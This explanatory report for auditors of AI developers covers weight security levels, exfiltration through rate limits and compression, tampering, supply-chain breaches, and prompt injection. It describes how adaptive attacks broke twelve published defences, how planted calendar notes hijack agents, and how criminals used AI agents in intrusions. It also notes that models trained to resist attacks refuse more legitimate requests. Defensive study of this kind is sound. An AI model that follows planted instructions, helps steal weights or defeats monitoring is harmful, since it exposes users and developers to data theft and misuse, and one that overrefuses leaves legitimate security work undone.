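### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined a security level for each of its five attacker categories, and these levels are now the usual terms for discussing how well a developer protects its weights.

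| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login, standard commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, elite outside attack teams, two independent layers of security |
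| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, extreme limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

Each level has a definition (the attackers it should stop) and a benchmark (the minimum measures that RAND's experts thought this would require). An auditor should distinguish between the two, because a company could meet the SL3 benchmark and still lose its weights to a criminal gang. RAND offers the benchmarks as guidance and says they are not a compliance regime.

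The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the higher levels ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They strongly agreed on confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted in memory so that only protected hardware can decrypt them, though it wasn't ready for production in 2024. RAND also judged then that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

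### Where developers say they stand

Anthropic adopted a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. State programmes that specifically target the company are out of scope, as are about ten other groups with state-level resources.

ASL-3 covers "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to the systems that process the weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it. The standard therefore excludes the employees best placed to take the weights, although two-party control offers some protection against them. RAND's SL3 does not exclude these insiders.

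*Closing the AI Security Gap* nonetheless rates frontier companies as broadly SL3. That rating may be too high if other developers define insider risk the way Anthropic does.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that the framework doesn't list the measures for each level, because the company expects them to change substantially. This is a fair reason not to fix the list permanently, but it leaves outsiders without a current one to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies, which describe only what the companies intend to do.

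Third parties audited the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and the company holds general security certifications that require audits. It also hires penetration testers, but its account of ASL-3 doesn't include their results. The same account lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work, so some existed in May 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets rules for external review of the company's regular Risk Reports. The February 2026 report included a section on security controls, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered a different section, on the risks of AI doing AI research. The public evidence that any frontier developer has reached SL3 therefore comes mostly from the developers' own descriptions.

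Whether SL3 is enough depends on the threat model. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that it suits current models, mainly because it should stop criminals from stealing weights and publishing them. The article accepts that real assurance would need SL5, but argues that even a careful company shouldn't be the only one to adopt it, partly because less careful rivals would then rush it. By RAND's definition, SL3 doesn't keep weights safe from a state, and this argument about competition gives no reason to think otherwise.

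### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The enormous size of weight files helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one gigabit a second, a thief could send it out in about two and a quarter hours. If the company caps all outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same transfer takes 100 days.

Anthropic has introduced such limits, which it calls egress bandwidth controls. In 2025 it described them as preliminary but expected them to become tight enough over time that even a thief who had seriously compromised Anthropic's systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

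The 100-day figure assumes that the cap covers every way out of the network, that an intruder can't raise it, that nobody carries the weights out on a disk, and that customers can manage with 10 gigabytes a day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. A 10-gigabyte cap would then serve about 333,000 users, or allow fewer than 7,000 images at 1.5 megabytes each. A service with 100 million users would need 300 such caps, probably on separate groups of servers that each hold a copy of the model. A thief with access to several groups could take a different part of the weights from each.

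This may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about rate limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

A company can ease the problem by compressing what it sends to customers. If the server and the customer both run the same small model, the server only has to send what that model fails to predict. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) first had a model rewrite answers more briefly, then compressed them this way to about 3% of their original size. At that ratio, 300 megabytes a day would serve the same 333,000 users, and stealing a terabyte at that rate would take about nine years. The method requires extra computing at both ends, and the answers differ in wording from the originals.

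Rinberg and colleagues also report that a small model improved its answers by asking a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions. On problems that only the stronger models had solved, the small model then got between 7% and 72% right, depending on the benchmark. But on most benchmarks it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from trying the problem again.

### How compression and patience weaken a cap

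Developers normally compress a model only as far as they can while still running it efficiently. A thief can compress it further and repair the damage afterwards with extra training. Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared codebook, did the same for the remaining errors, and later retrained the restored model. They tested the results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The table applies their compression rates to the trillion-parameter model under the 10-gigabyte cap.

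| Bits per parameter | Size | Days to leave | What the experiments found at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 100 | Starting point |
| 2.26 | 283 GB | 28 | A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 61.2% |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 14 | A 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 56.5% to 54.9% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | about 1 | Low numerical error in a 70-billion-parameter model's weights, but no test of its abilities |

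Brown and colleagues claim compression of 16 to 100 times, but they measure it from weights stored at 16 bits each. For a company that already stores its model at 8 bits, those factors are halved. The evidence on large models is also thin. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more from compression than the smaller one, though it also got only a twentieth as much repair training, and the highest compression rate has not been tested on large models. Still, an auditor who accepts a 100-day estimate should ask how it would change if the thief needed to move only a seventh of the data.

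A slower transfer gives the company more time to notice the theft. If the company has a fixed chance p of noticing it each day, and the transfer takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. When p is 5%, a 100-day transfer succeeds about 0.6% of the time and a 14-day transfer about 49%. When p is 0.1%, they succeed about 90% and 99% of the time, so a cap on the transfer rate achieves very little unless the monitoring is good. The formula leaves out the possibility that a thief who sends more data each day is easier to spot.

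An intruder may be able to steal model weights without exceeding any limit. In one scenario from Brown and colleagues, an intruder hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to 200,000 fake accounts, using a tenth of the text. Extracting a 3.6-terabyte model, the size they assume for GPT-4, would take 6,000 days. With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, the intruder would have about a 0.2% chance of success. Compressing the model by a factor of 32 would cut the time to 188 days and raise the chance of success to 83%. If each account also received one image a day, extracting the compressed model would take under four days.

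The researchers also tried changing the weights regularly, in ways that don't affect the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. An attacker could partly undo this with standard matrix algebra. A hidden watermark recording where and when the company stored each copy worked better and survived a short round of fine-tuning. The watermark can't prevent a theft but could help the company trace one. Nobody has tested it against a thief trying to remove it.

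### Altering weights instead of taking them

Limits on outgoing data offer almost no protection against sabotage, because a saboteur only has to change a file, while a thief has to get a terabyte out. RAND left tampering out of its study, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has drawn up comparable security levels for it. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) lists both theft of a model's weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents.

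Crude damage to model weights is fairly easy to find. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and score how well each one predicts text, so if someone sets weights to zero or adds random noise, the sudden drop in score stands out. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an intruder replacing the weights with a poisoned version, which could score as well as the original.

The main defence against altered weights is to sign each checkpoint. When a stage of training ends, the company computes the checkpoint file's hash and uses a secret key to sign both the hash and a record of the data, code and earlier checkpoint used to produce the file. The next system verifies the signature before loading the file. An auditor can test this by changing one number in a spare copy and checking whether the servers reject it.

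A valid signature, like a hash, doesn't rule out earlier poisoning, and an insider who controls the key can sign anything. Companies convert models to lower precision to make them cheaper to run, and Smith and Ingram describe research in which the conversion triggers hidden behaviour. The original would then pass every test while customers used a compromised version. The company should therefore sign and test the version it deploys.

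### Known breaches and compromised software

In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to Python's main public package repository. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and in some setups the standard installation tool installed the malicious package instead of the real one. The package sent the attackers usernames, network addresses, system settings and files from users' home directories. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in these settings and directories, so a package like this could lead to a larger break-in.

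Model files can also carry malicious code. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. The models used a common file format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file, and researchers were still finding new examples in early 2025. Other researchers discovered flaws in the build system of TensorFlow, another major framework, and these flaws would have let an attacker publish a malicious official release.

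Attackers have also targeted AI companies directly. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a security incident from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic contained it quickly, within 90 minutes of learning of it, and reported that nobody took weights or customer data. In 90 minutes, an uncapped line at one gigabit a second can carry 675 gigabytes, more than enough for the compressed models in the table. An intruder can also use the time before the company notices.

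None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by intrusion. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable attackers are the least likely to be caught.

### A guarded product and an open training cluster

An auditor hired to examine "the model" may look only at the public API, since that is what customers see, even though the training and research systems also hold copies of the weights.

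This is one of the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues warn about. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing the weights through the API's servers in a given year and a 20% chance through the research cluster. If the two are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or 20.8%. Cutting the risk through the API's servers tenfold, to 0.1%, would reduce the total only to about 20.1%. The auditor could correctly report a large improvement in the product's security even though the chance of theft had hardly changed.

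This pattern is likely because a server that answers customers does one job and sends predictable traffic, which makes unusual activity easier to spot and limits easier to set. Researchers, by contrast, need to move large files, run unfamiliar code and install new packages, and each of these gives an attacker an opening. The training cluster also holds the newest model, often before any public product exists for an auditor to test. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

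The auditor's inventory of copies of the weights should also record what limits the data leaving each network that holds one. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes trial thefts of the weights. An ordinary researcher's account is a better starting point for these than the public API.

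## Inputs crafted to make a model misbehave

An attacker who can't alter or steal a model may still find an input that makes it do the wrong thing. Researchers first studied such inputs in programs that classify images, where the problem has a simple mathematical form. Language models have the same weakness, and it matters more now that they send emails and run commands for their users.

### The smallest change that flips an answer

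An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Write x for the original input, δ for the change and f(x) for the model's answer. The attacker looks for

the smallest ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. For images, researchers often use the largest change to any single pixel, since a picture looks much the same to a person if every pixel changes only a little.

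The problem is easy to solve for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers "yes" if the total score s(x) is positive. Suppose the attacker can change each input by up to ε. The best attack lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score down together. A "yes" becomes a "no" once ε exceeds

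s(x) / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With inputs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, weights of 2, −1 and 3, and b = −1.2, the score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.3. The sizes of the weights add up to 6, so the threshold is 0.3 / 6 = 0.05. Changing each input by 0.05, to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.25, brings the score to exactly zero, and going any further in the same directions flips the answer.

The attack gets easier as the number of inputs grows. If a picture has 10,000 pixels and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, changing each pixel by 0.02 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) can move the score by 2. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. A classifier can therefore classify noisy pictures well and still fail on one an attacker designed.

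An attacker with white-box access to a neural network can calculate how its score responds to a small change in each pixel. Because the network isn't linear, the attacker changes the image slightly, recalculates, and repeats. Vassilev and colleagues mention well-known cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

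### From pictures to language

Nobody can change a word by 2%, so the method of small steps works badly on text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe one such attack that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of just 20 tokens. But an attacker on a language model has an advantage too, because the change usually doesn't have to be small. The problem becomes

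choose text a, from everything the attacker could supply, to maximise P(attacker's goal | all the text the model reads, including a).

A user attempting a jailbreak can write the whole conversation, whereas an attacker using prompt injection controls only a web page, email or file and may not know what the user will ask for. But the injection attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company. Banning accounts is therefore a reasonable defence against jailbreaks but nearly useless against injection, because the account used belongs to the victim.

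### Why prompt injection resists repair

An agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any documents into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates each new token from the whole sequence. The software can mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give less authority to text from documents. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but cleverly written ones may still work.

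Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending a database its commands and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no obvious equivalent, because a model has to interpret a document to summarise it or answer questions about it.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would also make agents much less useful, because a user may want an agent to work through a to-do list in an email or follow a program's installation guide. The same sentence can be a legitimate instruction or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user asked for. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

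### From planted text to unauthorised action

AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, includes a typical case in which an attacker puts a note in the description of a calendar event. Later, the victim asks an AI assistant who is attending the event. The assistant calls its calendar tool, and the software adds the whole entry, including the note, to the text the model reads. The note presents an extra action, such as emailing a certain address, as something the assistant must do before it can answer. The assistant sends the email from the victim's account, then lists the attendees correctly.

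The email in the benchmark is a harmless greeting, but a real attacker could tell the assistant to email them the contents of the victim's inbox. The company's access controls wouldn't block that email, because the assistant has permission to send it. The victim may see only the correct list of attendees and have no reason to suspect an attack.

The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its tools. It can leak private files only if it can both read them and send data out. It could send the data by email, but being able to open a web page may be enough, because the agent can put the stolen data in the address it requests. An agent that can run commands or make payments can do damage without leaking anything.

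An attack can outlast the document that carried it if the agent has memory. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and a hijacked agent might save the attacker's instruction as one of its user's preferences. Deleting the original calendar event would then not stop the attack, because the agent would read its own note the next time it started. This resembles poisoning retrieval data, except that the agent writes the bad entry itself.

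When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. An agent that browses the web may be unable to do harm itself, but it might pass a planted instruction to one that can pay invoices. The second agent may also be more likely to follow an instruction from another agent than one from a web page. If each hijacked agent passes the instruction to 20 others, and each of those has a 10% chance of following it, every hijacked agent hijacks two more on average and the attack can keep spreading. At 2%, the average is 0.4 and the attack normally dies out. These numbers are illustrative, but a modest improvement in each agent's resistance could matter a lot in a large group.

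### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported breaking twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but developers generally test against a fixed list of old attacks or use automated attacks that take no account of the defence.

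The attacks all repeat a cycle of proposing text, scoring the system's response, and revising the most promising candidates. In the version used for most of the injection tests, one language model wrote the candidates and another scored them from 1 to 10. This version could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. For several other defences, the researchers trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning. They also ran a contest with over 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

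The table gives the search results for an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns show the share of scenarios in which the attacker achieved their goal, first with AgentDojo's standard attack text and then with up to 800 adaptive queries.

| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | 75% | 28% | 99% |
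| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, so an auditor who used only that attack would have passed both. The auditor would also have passed OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, since it resisted the fixed attack in every scenario, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of them.

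This attacker arguably had unrealistic advantages, because after each attempt it received feedback on how the system had responded, including the classifiers' confidence scores, which somebody planting text on a web page would rarely see. Nasr and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, rather than how much effort it would take. The defences did increase the effort somewhat. Successful attacks typically needed 13 queries against the undefended Gemini agent and 46 against the one with PIGuard. That could discourage a casual attacker, but it's a small obstacle for anyone who can practise on their own copy of the product.

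Keeping a defence secret also gave only limited protection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search broke MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with a full description.

Together, the contest participants succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual participant reached 75%. Human testers may since have lost that advantage. OpenAI later tested GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, on a copy of an earlier injection contest. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, but the gap is large enough that an auditor who relies only on human testers could miss many successful attacks.

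### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt at an attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report* published ahead of its 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that skilled attackers using prompt injection got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. The estimate draws on a public contest that produced over 60,000 successful attacks, and covers major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. A success rate of 6.7% per attempt would produce this result, since 1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.50. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model resists 93% of attacks even though an attacker with ten tries has an even chance of success.

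Real results depart from the formula, as the next table shows for four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, a technology news site. The rest come from Anthropic's system card (its published account of a model's tests), as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

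| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, injection benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

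The reported figures are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose the attacker has a 13.4% chance per attempt in half of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is still 6.7%, but the success rate within ten attempts falls from 50% to 38%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. If attempts within a scenario are independent, variation between scenarios can only lower the success rate relative to the formula.

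An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model made almost no progress at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. A success rate measured over its early attempts would have greatly underestimated its later success. An auditor should therefore measure success over many attempts instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

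Attackers can also make many attempts at once. If 10,000 agents read a planted page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, the attacker hijacks 20 of them on average. The average is the same if the attempts aren't independent, but the attack might then hijack none on most days and hundreds on a few.

### What the newest figures measure

Published success rates have fallen sharply since the models behind the ten-attempt figure. On the injection benchmark in Anthropic's system card, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison, and its own model did best, but the drop from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 at least compares models from the same developer.

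Results vary as much between tests as they do between models. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker got past Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The higher figure is 14 times the 0.5% that the same model scored on the injection benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also reports different failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol: about 0.05% when a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and 3.77% when the instructions are in material that the agent reads. A buyer who saw only the first rate would underestimate the risk to an agent by a factor of about 75.

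Even comparing two versions of the same model can be difficult. In tests where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reported attack success rates of 0% for Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning and 17.8% on the first attempt for the newer Opus 4.6. The newer model may be more vulnerable to these attacks, or Anthropic may have made the test harder. People also drop or change the labels on these figures when they repeat them. The Decoder presents the Opus 4.5 figures in the table above as a general benchmark, while VentureBeat attributes the same numbers to coding.

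Anthropic claims that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. However, the company used its own software and attackers, and the same model still failed 2.0% of the time on the injection benchmark when attackers had 15 attempts. The Decoder's suggestion that browser-based prompt injection may be solved therefore seems premature. Opus 4.6 also resisted all 200 attempts in one setting, a restricted coding environment, according to a table published by SuperAlign.

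In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so this figure means little without the refusal rate for legitimate requests. Jailbreak resistance can also fall in later versions. thezvi, a newsletter that reviews system cards, quotes OpenAI as saying it observed regressions in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI adjusted the models in response, which partly solved the problem.

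Many jailbreak tests consist of one message and one reply, but a real user can keep talking. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study of closed models, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the models' ranking changed when the attacker could continue the conversation. An auditor who used only single messages might therefore recommend the wrong model.

### What the defences cost

Developers can train a model to resist attacks by showing it examples and rewarding the right response. Ideally, they would choose the weights θ to

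minimise the average, over ordinary inputs x, of max over a of L(θ; x, a),

where L is high when attack text a makes the model misbehave. The "max" means that the developer has to keep finding the worst attack on the current version of the model, and find it again after every change. Training on a saved collection of attacks replaces that search with a list, and the model may learn to resist little beyond the list.

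This probably explains some of Nasr and colleagues' results. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks. In earlier work on images, training gave meaningful protection only when it included a new search for attacks at each step, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. GPT-Red could make such a search more practical for language models, since it learned by competing against models that were defending themselves.

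Training a model to refuse more attacks can also make it refuse honest users. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A security team trying to fix its own software may find the safer model less useful.

A company can add a classifier without retraining its model. The classifier reads the model's input or output and blocks anything that looks like an attack. But a successful injection can look like an ordinary office memo, so a filter strict enough to catch it will also block real memos. With Protect AI's classifier, the Gemini agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%, and the adaptive attack still worked in 90% of scenarios.

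Stacking several classifiers helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Two filters that each independently miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, but an adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues beat combinations of filters as well as single ones. Classifiers may still be worth having against unskilled attackers. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.6 cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts in its graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%. That is an improvement, but not nearly enough for an agent with access to a bank account.

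Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text, and to limit what can happen when it does. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent decides which tools to use from the user's request alone, before it reads anything untrusted. If the plan is to look up an event and list the attendees, a note planted in the event can't add a step that sends an email. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their main tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most scenarios.

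If such a design rules out an attack, p is zero, and the attack will fail no matter how many times it is tried. No training method or classifier has offered that guarantee. But the agent can't complete tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as doing whatever a customer's email asks. The attacker may also be able to corrupt the content of a permitted step. For example, if the plan already includes sending a summary to the user's manager, planted text could make the summary false.

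Information-flow control allows more flexibility by tracking where data came from. The software labels a web page as untrusted or a file as confidential, and anything the agent derives from them keeps the label. A fixed rule can then stop untrusted text from triggering a payment, or confidential text from leaving the company. Microsoft has developed one such system, FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, and also uses spotlighting, one of the twelve broken defences, as one layer among several. The rules depend on correct labels, and if an agent mixes many sources, nearly everything it does may soon need an exception.

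The company can also ask the user for approval. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI feature called Safe Url, which looks for signs that an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It shows the user exactly what the agent would send and blocks the action unless the user agrees. This seems sensible for rare and serious actions, but people who see dozens of such requests a day are likely to approve them without reading, and an agent that keeps stopping for permission saves its user less time.

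### What a fair test requires

The testers should know how the defences work and have time to design attacks against them. An auditor should use both people and automated attackers, and give them feedback from the system while they develop their attacks. If a real attacker wouldn't get this feedback under the threat model, the auditor can run a second test without it, but shouldn't skip the first. If strong attackers fail, that is useful evidence that the defences work, although it doesn't prove that no attack exists.

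Testing eighty scenarios with up to 800 queries each could require 64,000 runs of the agent for a single configuration. An auditor who can't do that many runs should cover fewer scenarios instead of allowing only one or two attempts at each, and choose the scenarios in which a hijacked agent could do the most damage. The auditor should report the share of scenarios broken after one attempt, ten attempts and the maximum number of attempts, as well as the share of individual attempts that worked. In one scenario in Nasr and colleagues' contest, only 0.4% of submissions got past MELON with a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, but the participants did break that scenario.

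Auditors should check a sample of the scores by hand. Automated graders are models too, and Nasr and colleagues found that an attacking model could earn high scores by exploiting the scoring method without achieving its goal. A grader can also miss successful attacks, for example if it reads only the agent's final answer and the agent sent an unauthorised email several steps earlier.

The auditor also needs to test the system that customers use, with its real tools, permissions, memory and filters, in an isolated copy where a successful attack can't hurt anyone. Testing the model alone would miss both the safeguards and the dangers that the surrounding software adds. For an agent with memory, the auditor can plant a harmless instruction, delete the document that carried it, and check whether the agent follows the instruction in a new session. For a group of agents, the auditor can give one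 of them a marked message and record which other agents it reaches and what permissions they have.

Restrictions on an agent's actions need a different test, because a system with weak restrictions can still get a good result if the model happens to resist the attacks. The auditor can replace the model with a script that always does what the attacker wants, then see which actions the rest of the system allows. If the script can empty a mailbox or approve a payment, the company is relying on the model's resistance to prevent those actions.

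Finally, the auditor should run ordinary tasks with every defence switched on and report how many the agent completes. A company that finds the defences too restrictive may loosen them once the audit is over.

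## How attackers' own use of AI changes the threat

RAND's five categories assume that a serious operation needs money, experts and staff. An attacker with a capable model needs fewer experts and staff, so an auditor who judges a group by its size may put it in too low a category.

### What AI gives an attacker

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic judges what attackers gained from AI by how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of their operations. Depth is roughly how far an attacker gets into each target. AI also reduces the skill an attacker needs.

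Speed matters because defenders need time to react. If a security team reviews its alerts every eight hours, an intruder who takes two days faces six reviews. One who takes three hours and starts at a random time has a five-in-eight chance of finishing before the next review. The faster intruder can beat a defence that would have stopped the slower one, even with no more skill.

AI can make less valuable targets worth attacking by lowering the cost of each attack. If an attack costs $10,000 in labour and succeeds 5% of the time, the attacker needs targets worth more than $200,000 to profit. If AI cuts the cost to $500, targets worth just over $10,000 become profitable. A company that was too small to interest professional attackers may now have to include them in its threat model.

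AI models can also help attackers get deeper into a company's systems by helping them understand unfamiliar ones. Some companies have relied on an unusual internal set-up to slow intruders down, but this works less well against an attacker whose model can read the documentation and write a new script in minutes.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI agents, rather than in their technical ability.

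Using AI does not give an attacker a bribed engineer or a government's legal powers, so a threat model should list which of the attacker's resources AI has increased.

### Five intrusion cases

Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. It is also reporting on its own product, and cases like these make Claude look powerful and Anthropic's investigators look effective, so the selection probably leans towards dramatic cases.

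The fastest intrusions involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that developers had left in the code. In one breach, an attacker used a single stolen developer token (a code that stands in for a password) to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work, and the people directing such agents often didn't understand the systems they were attacking.

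In the clearest case of a small attacker doing the work of a large one, a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations. The activist got inside at least 14 of them. Claude helped develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common website system, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, so other people paid for the computing and the activist's requests blended in with theirs. By headcount, this was an OC1 attacker, but few threat models for an amateur would include a new exploit.

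A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates. The group used AI agents to look for flaws in security products, write code to exploit them and test the code on lab copies, repeating this until something worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real, though the group confirmed several flaws in one major security product.

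CNA (2026) reports that Anthropic links a fourth operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government has connected to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. People chose the targets and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. The group probably already ranked near the top of RAND's scale, so AI saved it labour without moving it up a category. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' safety frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally have no thresholds for groups like this one.

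The fifth case bears most directly on an audit of an AI company. A Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel booking and financial platforms planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated system for running tests. The instructions caused the sandbox to expose its credentials, including the vendor's API keys for several AI providers. A follow-on campaign tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Other groups have targeted evaluators in search of restricted models, so auditors should assume that attackers may target their test systems too.

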